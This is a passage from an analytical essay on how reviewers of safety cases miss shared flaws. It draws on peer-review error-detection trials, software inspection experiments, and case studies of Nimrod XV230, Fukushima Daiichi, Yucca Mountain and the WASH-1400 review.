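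Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold such extreme beliefs, and they do not say how often the effect would occur in practice. But the reasoning is familiar from ordinary reviews, where a regulator may reasonably wonder whether a panel with no objections to a long and difficult safety case read it carefully.

A second argument is most useful when it would still hold if the most doubtful assumption in the first were false. If the first argument uses a Kd measured on crushed rock, another laboratory's measurements on crushed rock would not qualify, even if the laboratories worked independently, because both results depend on the correction for crushing. Evidence of how far natural uranium has moved through the same bedrock might qualify, because it doesn't depend on that correction. It would be uncertain for other reasons, such as how the groundwater had changed over time.

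## How many flaws reviewers find in experiments

The earlier example of a five-member panel assumed that each reviewer finds half of the flaws they can see. Researchers have measured the real rate at medical journals by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewers report, and they found that it is closer to a quarter or a third.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average. The trial was mainly about anonymity, so some reviewers received a copy without the authors' names and some had to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected how many weaknesses they found. Hiding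 the names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, though the data were also just compatible with no effect.

A larger trial gave a similar result. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers in turn to 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. On average the reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

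Reviewers most often spotted biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60 per cent of those who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

This variation makes a panel weaker than we would expect from the average rate. If each of five reviewers has a 29 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, and they miss flaws independently, all five will miss about 18 per cent of the flaws. Suppose instead that half the flaws are easy, with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and half are hard, with an 8 per cent chance. The average is still 29 per cent, but all five reviewers will miss 3 per cent of the easy flaws and 66 per cent of the hard ones, or about 35 per cent overall.

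The counts may understate what reviewers notice. Times Higher Education printed a letter from someone who had unknowingly reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely. That review was enough for an editor to reject the paper, but it would have scored at most three out of eight. A regulator needs a fuller list, because a developer will repair the first three flaws and submit the safety case again.

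Training helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) is an earlier account of the *BMJ* trial, in which some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-taught package and the rest had no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Six months after the training, the benefit was no longer apparent.

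Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials up to April 2022, is slightly more favourable to training. In the one trial it used for error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. But this is probably not independent support, because the figures seem to come from the last round of the experiment with the three *BMJ* papers. The trial had 418 reviewers, which matches the smallest number who read any of those papers according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of academic peer review. Whichever result is used, a short course helped reviewers find only about half an error or one error more out of nine, so it is unlikely to make up for a shortage of experienced reviewers.

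### Giving each reader a different task

Changing what reviewers do seems to help more than training them. Software developers often inspect a document before anyone builds on it. Several people read it separately, then meet to list its faults. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta tested three ways of organising the reading, first with 48 graduate students and then with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

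The participants worked in teams of three and had two hours to read a specification for a water-level monitor or a car's cruise control. Everyone received a description of the kinds of fault that might occur. Some teams had only this description, and others also had a checklist of questions. In the remaining teams, each member followed a "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions. The table shows the average share of known faults that a team reported.

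| Team and document | No further help | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water-level monitor | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water-level monitor | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

Teams with scenarios found the most faults in every row, even though Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered. Teams with the checklist did no better than teams with no further help. Each figure for the professionals comes from only two inspections, so the sizes of the differences are rough.

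The best-known industrial comparison took place at Bosch Telecom in Germany, during a training course for 60 professional developers. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, ran it three times, with 20 developers each time. Every developer tried two methods of inspecting code in pairs. With the first, both members of a pair used the same one-page checklist of 27 questions. With the second, each took a different perspective. One acted as a code analyst, writing down what each function did and comparing that with the specification. The other acted as a tester, devising test cases and working through the code by hand to see what it would produce.

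Pairs with assigned perspectives found more distinct defects, with less effort per defect. The study did not test whether either method was better than the developers' usual informal checks, because the company did not want to pay for that comparison. Laitenberger and colleagues mention two other experiments, with students, that did not confirm the advantage of scenarios based on types of defect, though five such experiments taken together did favour the scenarios.

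Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that checklists do poorly because people usually compile them from known defects, so a reader who relies on one pays less attention to anything new. A procedure that makes the reader produce something, such as a test case, can reveal a fault that nobody thought to list. A regulator could apply this to a Kd by asking one reviewer to recalculate it from the notebook and another to list every difference between conditions in the flask and in the bedrock. However, reviewers with separate tasks produce lists of flaws with little overlap, which makes it harder to estimate how many flaws remain.

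### What gets lost in meetings

Porter and Votta also compared each team's final list with the lists its members had made before the meeting. At their meetings, the professionals found new faults equal to 5.0 per cent of the known total, but dropped 6.7 per cent that a member had already found. For the students, the figures were 3.9 and 7.2 per cent. The net losses were too small to distinguish from zero, but the meetings didn't produce the gain people expect from discussion.

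Colleagues may have persuaded a reviewer that a real fault was not one, or the reviewer may have forgotten why something looked wrong. The meetings in the experiment took place a day or two after the reading. In industry the gap is more often a week or two, which could increase the losses.

Meetings have other uses, such as removing false alarms. But these results are another reason to keep each reviewer's original comments as well as the panel's consensus.

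### Two readers of three safety cases

Gaps in a safety argument are more open to dispute than faults in a specification, which are usually easy to recognise once somebody points them out. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found this in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, for which two of them separately read three industrial safety cases. They looked for fallacies, or steps where the reasons given do not support the conclusion. The two readers judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, and had no expert knowledge of the subjects.

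Two of the cases came from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. One was for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, and the other was a preliminary one for managing the whole airspace as one system. The third was for a nuclear waste repository in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. For the repository case, the table leaves out a supposed fallacy that the readers later agreed was sound reasoning.

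| Safety case | Found by reader A | Found by reader B | Found by both | Different fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The two readers agreed on only 8 of the 45 fallacies. Some of the difference arose because the argument for vertical separation repeated one weak inference 15 times, and reader B marked every instance while reader A stopped after the first few. If that inference is counted once, they agreed on only 5 of 31. In the same case, each reader marked two passages as ambiguous, but they chose different passages.

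The readers then discussed their findings and agreed on a combined list. As in the Ispra exercises, the separate lists are more informative than the agreed one. Reader A had more training in logic and found a wider variety of fallacies. They had no answer key, so a long list could reflect sharper reading or a looser idea of what counts as a fallacy.

Both readers noticed a serious flaw in the argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe. The argument left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next.

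Both readers thought the repository case was the most convincing of the three, but reader A found two places where it left out key evidence. Greenwell and colleagues criticise it for relying on a panel's judgement about which scenarios to study without saying which scenarios the panel rejected, if any, or why. They also point out that it described its treatment of uncertainty as conservative but gave no evidence. A careful reader can spot such omissions without knowing any geology.

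### Asking why a system might be unsafe

People who write a safety case are also prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported an experiment on whether the notation people use for a safety case affects the structure of their argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a type of diagram that links claims to the evidence for them. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cites the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because an analyst who uses it sets out to find an argument that the system is safe.

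According to Hobbs, the software company BlackBerry QNX prepared safety cases for its operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and auditors accepted all of them. For the 2018 version, QNX asked its engineers to record every doubt they could think of and then try to eliminate it. This exposed more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed.

For example, programmers had to publish the results of an automated check when they submitted code for review. When the safety team asked whether they did this, they said yes, and a random audit supported their answer. When the team asked whether they could think of any exceptions, some said that colleagues did not always repeat the check after revising the code. They had been worried about this for some time but had not found a good time to mention it. Asking the same question at Yucca Mountain might have revealed the air-temperature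 error.

The comparison had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from a fresh look at a familiar product. Hobbs also says that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes. Still, rewording a question takes very little effort, and here it led people to raise problems they already knew about.

In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts search for defeaters without much structure and rely heavily on their own judgement and creativity. It sorts published examples into seven categories to give reviewers a more systematic guide. In one example, the claim is that a drone's battery has enough charge to finish a flight, and the defeater is that the battery monitor might be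 uncalibrated.

Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the categories on a safety case they were developing themselves, but did not run a trial with separate groups of reviewers. They acknowledge that a list based on existing literature may reinforce known patterns and overlook new risks. Laitenberger and colleagues saw the same weakness in checklists.

### The evidence for safety-case methods

Another proposed remedy is to write the argument in formal logic so that a computer can check it. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon examined 20 papers on this idea. Six of them claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in a safety case, but none offered substantial evidence.

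Graydon doubts that checking arguments by computer would catch the most common mistakes. A computer can detect an error in the form of an argument but not in what the words mean. A program given the rule that banks are next to rivers and the fact that the Desert Bank is a bank will derive that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that the argument confuses two meanings of "bank". Greenwell and colleagues found seven kinds of fallacy in the three safety cases they examined, and none was strictly an error of form.

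Graydon proposed several experiments, including one in which assessors judge whether the same evidence is sufficient. If their answers differ widely, some must be wrong, but similar answers could still reflect a shared bias.

The evidence for safety cases in general is also thin. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed it in *Safety Cases* and found very little research on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, for instance in following detailed technical standards. They regard reports of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, and the main study of effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. All three were at the University of York, where researchers had helped to develop the modern form of safety cases, so they had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

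Good experiments are difficult because companies rarely share their safety cases and few managers would pay to assure the same system twice. Habli and colleagues don't conclude that safety cases fail, but recommend watching engineers at work to find out how a safety case affects what people do. It might help mainly because writing it makes engineers understand their system better. If so, software that wrote the argument for them could remove much of the benefit, even if the finished document looked the same.

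### What carries over to hazards nobody can test

These detection rates probably do not apply to reviews of a waste repository's safety case. A journal reviewer usually works alone on a short paper, whereas the international team for SR 97 had eight members who questioned the developer for weeks. But a reviewer of a long safety case can still lose concentration, overlook an omission or trust a familiar method, just as a reviewer of a medical trial can. For both kinds of review, it seems worthwhile to have reviewers read separately, give them specific tasks and ask them directly about their doubts.

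None of the experiments can show how often reviewers share the authors' mistaken assumptions, because an experimenter can only plant an error that they recognise as one. Suppose a researcher removed the correction for crushed rock from a Kd study and sent the study to ten chemists. The result would show how often chemists overlook a correction that their field already knows about, but the researcher could not run the same test with a correction that nobody in the field had thought of.

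The faults in Porter and Votta's specifications were not planted, but the problem is similar. Porter and Votta compared the teams' findings with the faults they had found themselves, 42 in one document and 26 in the other. The total left out any fault they had missed, so missing it too did not lower a team's score.

The small overlap between the flaws that Greenwell's two readers found suggests that people overlook different things, in which case a second reader adds a lot. The overlap is not evidence about flaws that neither of them could see.

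### An experiment that could measure shared bias

To measure shared bias, researchers need flaws that come to light only after the review. Long-running physical experiments could provide them, such as tests of how far a dissolved tracer will move through a block of rock, or buried copper samples that are due to be retrieved.

Researchers might choose 40 such experiments shortly before the results are due. The scientists running each experiment would predict its result as a range and write down their reasons. Two panels of five would then review each prediction, one from the scientists' own field and one of equally qualified people trained in different methods. Each reviewer would work alone and list specific reasons why the prediction might fail. The researchers would seal these lists until the results arrived.

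Afterwards, investigators who had not seen the reviews would work out why the failed predictions were wrong. Judges who did not know which panel had written each comment would check whether any reviewer had named the cause.

Suppose 20 predictions fail, and each of five reviewers from the same field names the cause 30 per cent of the time. If the reviewers missed causes independently and all the causes were equally easy to see, all five would miss about 17 per cent of them, or three or four out of 20. If all five actually miss the same ten, something is making them fail together, perhaps because they share a bias or because some causes are hard for anyone to see.

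The second panel helps to separate these explanations because it reviews the same 20 failures. If it also misses ten, difficulty is the more likely explanation, although both fields could share the bias. If it misses only four, the first panel's training probably led it to overlook several causes, although the second panel might just contain better reviewers. To check this, the researchers could plant a few ordinary errors, such as a miscopied figure, in every prediction. If both panels find these equally often, a general difference in care is unlikely to explain the result.

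This would require 400 reviews. The *BMJ* trial recruited more than 400 people, but reading a medical paper takes hours, and a serious review of a corrosion model could take days. It would be hard to fill even the first panel in fields with few experts. The investigators might also misdiagnose a failure because they share the bias. The results would cover only assumptions that matter within the lifetime of the experiments.

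A cheaper version would create the bias on purpose. Researchers could teach students an unfamiliar subject from two textbooks, one of which contained a false assumption, and then ask panels of these students to review an argument that relied on it. Some panels would contain only students who had used the faulty book, and others would be mixed. Because the researchers would already know the error, they could test whether mixed panels, assigned tasks or a direct request for doubts helped expose a shared assumption. The experiment could not show how many such assumptions real experts hold.

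## Cases in which reviewers shared the authors' assumption

In some projects, even without an experiment, an accident or a new measurement contradicted an assumption that the authors and their reviewers shared. The lessons from such a case depend on what the reviewers had to decide and whether anyone at the time had reason to doubt the assumption.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 refuelled in the air on its way to a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a fire warning came from the bomb bay 11 minutes later. Five minutes later the crew made their last radio call, and a Harrier pilot flying above saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

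Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air through a bay low in the fuselage. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But the RAF's own Board of Inquiry had also identified the duct, and British and American accident investigators confirmed the Board's main conclusions.

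The Nimrod's duct dated from about 1969, an extension to it from about 1979 and the permanent refuelling equipment from about 1989. From 2002, military rules required a safety case for such aircraft. BAE Systems did the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

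BAE listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73, but did not properly assess it and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40 per cent of all the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

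QinetiQ should have caught this. It never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed employee to the critical meeting, where it asked no searching questions. It then approved BAE's work without reading any of the reports. The Independent quotes Haddon-Cave's view that the company had failed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience".

Haddon-Cave traced all this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Such a record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fleet's true rate were one catastrophic fire per 100,000 flying hours, we would expect three fires in 300,000 hours, but there would still be a 5 per cent chance of none. So 300,000 hours without a fire cannot rule out that rate with much confidence, let alone show that the rate is one per million hours. Part of the Nimrod's record also came from different conditions.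 The aircraft lacked the permanent refuelling equipment for about its first 20 years, and the RAF flew it much harder from the late 1990s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave called that a missed "wake up call".

An engineer could have checked for this hazard without waiting 10,000 years, by opening the bay and seeing fuel pipes close to a hot duct, with no fire suppression system. In the earlier model of a review panel, this was a flaw that any competent reader had a fair chance of noticing, rather than one invisible to every reviewer. QinetiQ had almost no chance of noticing it because its staff did not read the reports. The shared belief mattered mainly because it made reading them seem unnecessary.

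QinetiQ also had a financial reason to be agreeable. The National Audit Office's *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007) reports that the ministry sold a minority of the company's shares in a deal completed in February 2003, so it was both client and part-owner while QinetiQ was advising on the Nimrod. That relationship should have been disclosed, but it does not explain much by itself, because a client with 14 lives at stake should want to hear about a fire risk.

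The people most likely to object to the Nimrod safety case had no chance to do so. A later speech by Haddon-Cave, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), reports that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. Haddon-Cave added that Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

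Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming that the system was safe. *The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, goes further. It argues that reviewers have the same confirmation bias as the people who write safety cases, and that detailed rules based on historical precedent would work better. Habli and colleagues, who reject some other criticisms of safety cases, accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. But a rule based on precedent can also contain a shared assumption, as happened in Japan.

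### The tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi

Four of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood on ground 10 metres above the reference sea level. Japan's safety guideline stated that designers should consider tsunamis but did not specify how high a wave to assume. A subcommittee of engineers and seismologists proposed a standard way to calculate this height, in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002).

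The method divides the sea floor off north-eastern Japan into eight regions. For each region, the analyst takes the largest earthquake in the historical list and models the fault that caused it. The analyst then varies the fault's position, angle and other properties over many computer runs, and chooses the run that gives the highest wave at the plant. As a check, this "design tsunami" must be higher than any historical tsunami at the site. On average it was twice as high as the historical ones, which looked like a generous margin.

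The historical list limits both the calculation and the check. Its oldest earthquake off this coast dates from 1677, so in 2002 it covered 325 years. By then geologists had published evidence that very large tsunamis struck the coast every 800 to 1,100 years. If such tsunamis arrive at random, once every 1,000 years on average, the chance that 325 years contain none is:

e^(−325/1,000) ≈ 0.72

So a list of that length would probably not include one. Varying the fault's angle does not help if the fault is too small. The largest magnitude on the list for the region that produced the 1938 earthquakes off Fukushima was 7.9. The March 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, so its seismic moment (a measure of an earthquake's size) was about 45 times as large. It also broke through several regions at once, whereas the method treated them separately.

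A large tsunami, the Jogan tsunami, had struck in 869. But when analysts compared the results with records from the surrounding coast, the method allowed them to leave out historical tsunamis with no recorded heights near the site.

The subcommittee's published list gives about 50 names but no employers. The Japanese parliament's inquiry into the accident later found that in 2001 more than half of the 30 or so members and secretaries came from power companies, their research institute or an affiliate. The power companies had also paid for the work. NUREG-1297 would have required an explanation of why no experts with greater independence were available. But the subcommittee did not lack competence. One member, the seismologist Kenji Satake, later published a model of the Jogan tsunami that gave much higher waves at Fukushima.

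The method then appeared to gain independent support. According to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2016), it became the basis for a chapter of the electrical industry's design guidelines, and the International Atomic Energy Agency cited it in its reports, but neither use involved testing the list of earthquakes again.

The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) collects several estimates made by the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). All heights are measured from the reference sea level.

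| Year | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | The society's method | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the trench | 8.4–10.2 m, with flooding up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Satake's model of the Jogan tsunami | 8.7–9.2 m |
| 2009 | The society's method with new tide and seabed data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m, with flooding up to 15.5 m |

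The first estimate from 2008 followed a conclusion that the government's earthquake research headquarters published in July 2002, five months after the society's method appeared. The headquarters concluded that a large earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where the records showed none. TEPCO (2011) later published the two sets of maps together. The society's map divides the trench into separate sources, while the government's has one long zone running past Fukushima. The experts therefore disagreed, and TEPCO had calculated what this meant for its plant.

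TEPCO did not act on the higher figures. According to evidence at the later trial of its executives, Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, decided in July 2008 to refer the question to the society. In 2009 TEPCO and other operators asked the society to review the earthquake models, which would take about three years. The society had written the method that the new figures contradicted, though it was also a natural place to send a technical question. Meanwhile, TEPCO applied the old method again, got 6.1 metres and raised some seawater pumps to match.

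TEPCO's staff later gave the National Research Council's committee three reasons: no magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, neither the society nor government agencies thought a large source existed there, and the source of the Jogan tsunami was still uncertain. The first reason repeats the assumption in dispute. The second is hard to reconcile with the research headquarters' 2002 conclusion. The third was true, and the committee did not say the 2008 figures were certain. But it found TEPCO's lack of urgency puzzling, because the company had acted quickly on earthquakes. After an earthquake affected another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi, which proved useful in 2011.

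The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was supposed to be the outside check. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that it had failed to review TEPCO's tsunami studies or to ensure that modelling tools met international standards. TEPCO did not give the agency its highest tsunami estimate until 7 March 2011. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama 2012) reports that regulators and utility officials met about a worst-case scenario four days before the tsunami.

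The 2008 calculation of 15.7 metres came close to the actual 15.5 metres partly by luck, because it assumed a magnitude of 8.2 and the real earthquake released about 16 times as much energy. TEPCO might not have been able to finish a sea wall in time, but it could have raised the emergency generators and batteries or sealed the doorways. The committee thought these measures might have reduced the damage even if water still got in. The Onagawa plant, run by a different company and closer to the earthquake, stood at 14.8 metres, and a 13-metre tsunami did not reach its main buildings.

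### How much water flows through Yucca Mountain

Nobody died at Yucca Mountain, and the project's own measurements overturned the early estimates. DOE wanted to put nuclear waste about 300 metres underground, well above the water table, so the safety case depended on how much water would trickle down to it. Hydrologists express this as a depth of water per year, like rainfall.

In 1984 hydrologists at the USGS estimated that 0.5 to 4.5 millimetres of water a year entered the bedrock, out of about 170 millimetres of rain and snow. They thought softer layers near the top would carry most of this sideways, so much less would reach the repository. Physics seemed to support a low figure. The pores in the rock at that depth can carry at most about a millimetre a year, and they were not full. Hydrologists also believed that water would not run through the fractures until the pores beside them were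 saturated. If so, the total flow had to be less than the pores could carry.

For about a decade most of the project's work used flow rates of around a millimetre a year or less. DOE's 1995 performance assessment used two ranges, the higher of which went up to only 2 millimetres a year. In 1989 the NRC had reviewed DOE's plan for studying the site, but its task was to judge whether the planned tests were suitable, not to certify a flow rate.

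Those tests changed the estimate. USGS scientists lowered moisture-detecting neutron probes into about a hundred shallow boreholes and tracked the water after storms. On ridges with thin soil, it quickly entered fractures in the rock below. Their new map of infiltration, published in 1996, showed an average of about 5 millimetres a year, with much more in some places. In the same year, Los Alamos scientists reported chlorine-36 in samples from the exploratory tunnel, at levels that only nuclear weapons tests could easily explain. Most of that chlorine-36 had entered the atmosphere in the 1950s, so some water had apparently reached the tunnel in less than 50 years.

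The chlorine result is the weaker evidence, although it made the bigger impression. A later study led by the USGS could not reproduce it, and the two groups never agreed on why. The higher infiltration rates do not depend on the chlorine result. By 1998 DOE was using an average infiltration rate of nearly 8 millimetres a year for the present climate and about 42 for wetter future periods. The infiltration model in the e-mail affair was part of this later work, so the affair does not explain the low early figures.

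In 2001 Alan Flint and colleagues at the USGS, some of whom had made the new measurements, published a history of the change. It shows that the top of the 1984 range for water entering the ground was close to the later average, so the error was not simply an estimate ten times too low. The project's main mistake was in the next step, where it assumed that the upper layers would divert the water and that fractures would stay dry, so another laboratory could have checked every pore measurement and found nothing wrong.

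### Bredehoeft's collection of surprises

The hydrologists at Yucca Mountain were not unusually careless. The American hydrogeologist John Bredehoeft collected cases of what he called surprises, in which new data invalidated the accepted conceptual model. In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) put the rate of surprises at 20 to 30 per cent of model analyses. Voss (2005), in an editorial in the same journal, summarised this rate as roughly a quarter.

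Hydrologists calibrate a model by adjusting its parameters until it reproduces observed water levels. Bredehoeft (2003), in *From Models to Performance Assessment*, pointed out that they can often do this even when the conceptual model is wrong or incomplete. A reviewer may therefore take a good fit as support for a conceptual model that the fit did not test.

Bredehoeft called the data behind the rate limited, and they do not come from a random sample of groundwater studies. His references include several post-audits, which check a model's forecasts years later against what happened, for instance in Nebraska's Blue River basin and at the Idaho nuclear laboratory. People are more likely to write up a post-audit when the result is interesting, which would make the rate too high. But for many models nobody collects the new data that could reveal a surprise, which would make the rate too low.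 The figure is probably better used as evidence that such surprises are common than as a number in a calculation. A surprise also need not mean danger, since the new model may predict less contamination than the old one.

One of the papers Bredehoeft cites describes a case in which agreement between teams was little evidence that they were right. In an international exercise called HYDROCOIN, several teams used their own computer codes to simulate groundwater flowing over a salt dome. The exercise specified that salt should enter the water only by dispersion, a kind of slow mixing. The teams represented this by fixing the salt concentration along the boundary. In 1997 Leonard Konikow, Ward Sanford and Philip Campbell showed that a fixed concentration also lets flowing water carry salt away from the boundary, so the models released far too much. Once they corrected this, the answer depended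 very little on which code they used. Comparing the codes did not reveal the error because all the teams had represented the boundary in the same way. Re-analysis revealed it without an accident or new data.

Bredehoeft saw no ready remedy beyond collecting as much data as feasible, by several methods, and staying open to a different model. Geologists have long had stronger advice, to consider several hypotheses from the start. But *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* found that groundwater modellers rarely define and test rival hypotheses. Reviewers could ask them to do this before calibration begins, when adding a second hypothesis takes the least work.

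### A review that did not share the assumption

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power stations. The study, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and gave error bounds for its results. After criticism from outside scientists and questions in Congress, the NRC set up a review group in 1977 under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

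The Lewis committee reported in September 1978. It praised the study's logical method, which traces how combinations of failures can lead to an accident, and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. But the committee could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and believed the error bounds were "in general, greatly understated".

These two findings are consistent because the committee had found mistakes in both directions. The study took little account of operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which made the risk look too high. It also dealt poorly with failures that share a cause and might have left out some accidents, which made the risk look too low. Nobody could say which effect was larger, so the published range should have been wider.

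The treatment of linked failures shows how a judgement could pass for a calculation. Suppose two pumps each fail 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in a million. If they always fail together, it is 1 time in 1,000. Where the analysts did not know how strongly two failures were linked, they took the geometric mean of the two extremes:

√(1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/32,000

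There is no physical reason for the truth to lie there. If a tenth of each pump's failures came from a shared cause, such as a maintenance error, both would fail about 1 time in 10,000, three times as often. The committee complained that the study's statistical problems ranged from a lack of data to the invention of wrong methods.

The committee's remit probably helped, because it covered the critics' earlier comments and Rasmussen's replies, so the committee began with a list of objections. The members' different leanings probably helped too. Frank von Hippel was a well-known critic of the nuclear industry, Walter Loewenstein worked for the power companies' research institute, and Herbert Kouts had directed the government's reactor safety research while the study was under way. A strict reading of NUREG-1297 might have excluded Kouts, but the members did not all have the same reason to want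 the bounds narrow, and they signed a single report.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the findings and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years, so the study's central estimate implied about a 2 per cent chance of a core melt by that date. The accident fits the committee's view that the uncertainty was larger than the study claimed, though one accident can't prove that the estimate was wrong. The committee had already made its case from faults that anyone could check in the study itself.

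### What inquiries after disasters cannot measure

It would be easy to conclude from Nimrod and Fukushima that reviewers who think like the authors usually let disasters through. Inquiries cannot support this, because they examine only the failures. Suppose that 10 safety cases out of 1,000 end in disaster, and inquiries find that in 8 of the 10 the reviewers came from the authors' own circle. Everything then depends on how common such reviewers are among the other 990:

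| Safety cases with reviewers from the authors' circle | Disaster rate with such reviewers | Disaster rate with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 600 of 1,000 | 8 in 600, or 1.3% | 2 in 400, or 0.5% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 8 in 900, or 0.9% | 2 in 100, or 2% |

The inquiries' findings are the same in both rows, but in the second row the outsiders do worse. Nobody has counted the 990.

Inquiries also have the benefit of hindsight. H73 was one of dozens of open hazards on the Nimrod, and it stands out because it led to deaths. TEPCO's 15.7-metre tsunami estimate was one of several on file, and a careful engineer could have doubted it before 2011. Japanese courts have also found this difficult to judge. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay about 13 trillion yen in damages for failing to act, but a higher court overturned the order in June 2025. Japan's Supreme Court had upheld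 acquittals in the criminal case in March 2025.

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to ask whether a critic could have identified the fault on the day of the review, without knowing the outcome. The Nimrod review deserved strong criticism that day, because approving reports without reading them is wrong whether or not the aircraft later catches fire. The Fukushima case is less clear. Delaying a sea wall while experts disagreed might have been defensible, but keeping the high estimate from the regulator for over two years is harder to defend. The early hydrologists at Yucca Mountain seem to have been mostly unlucky. They had a plausible theory and few measurements, and DOE paid for the work that corrected them.

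### Shared ignorance and shared incentives

People can share a mistaken assumption because none of them knows better, or because all of them would lose something by questioning it. The cases differ in how far each reason applied.

| Case | Evidence against the assumption at the time | Who would have paid for acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Ruptured duct on XV227, hazards still open in BAE's reports | BAE Systems and the ministry |
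| Fukushima | Jogan deposits, the government's 2002 conclusion, TEPCO's 2008 figures | TEPCO and other power companies |
| Yucca Mountain, before the new measurements | Little direct evidence | DOE |
| HYDROCOIN | The equations themselves | Nobody, beyond some extra work |

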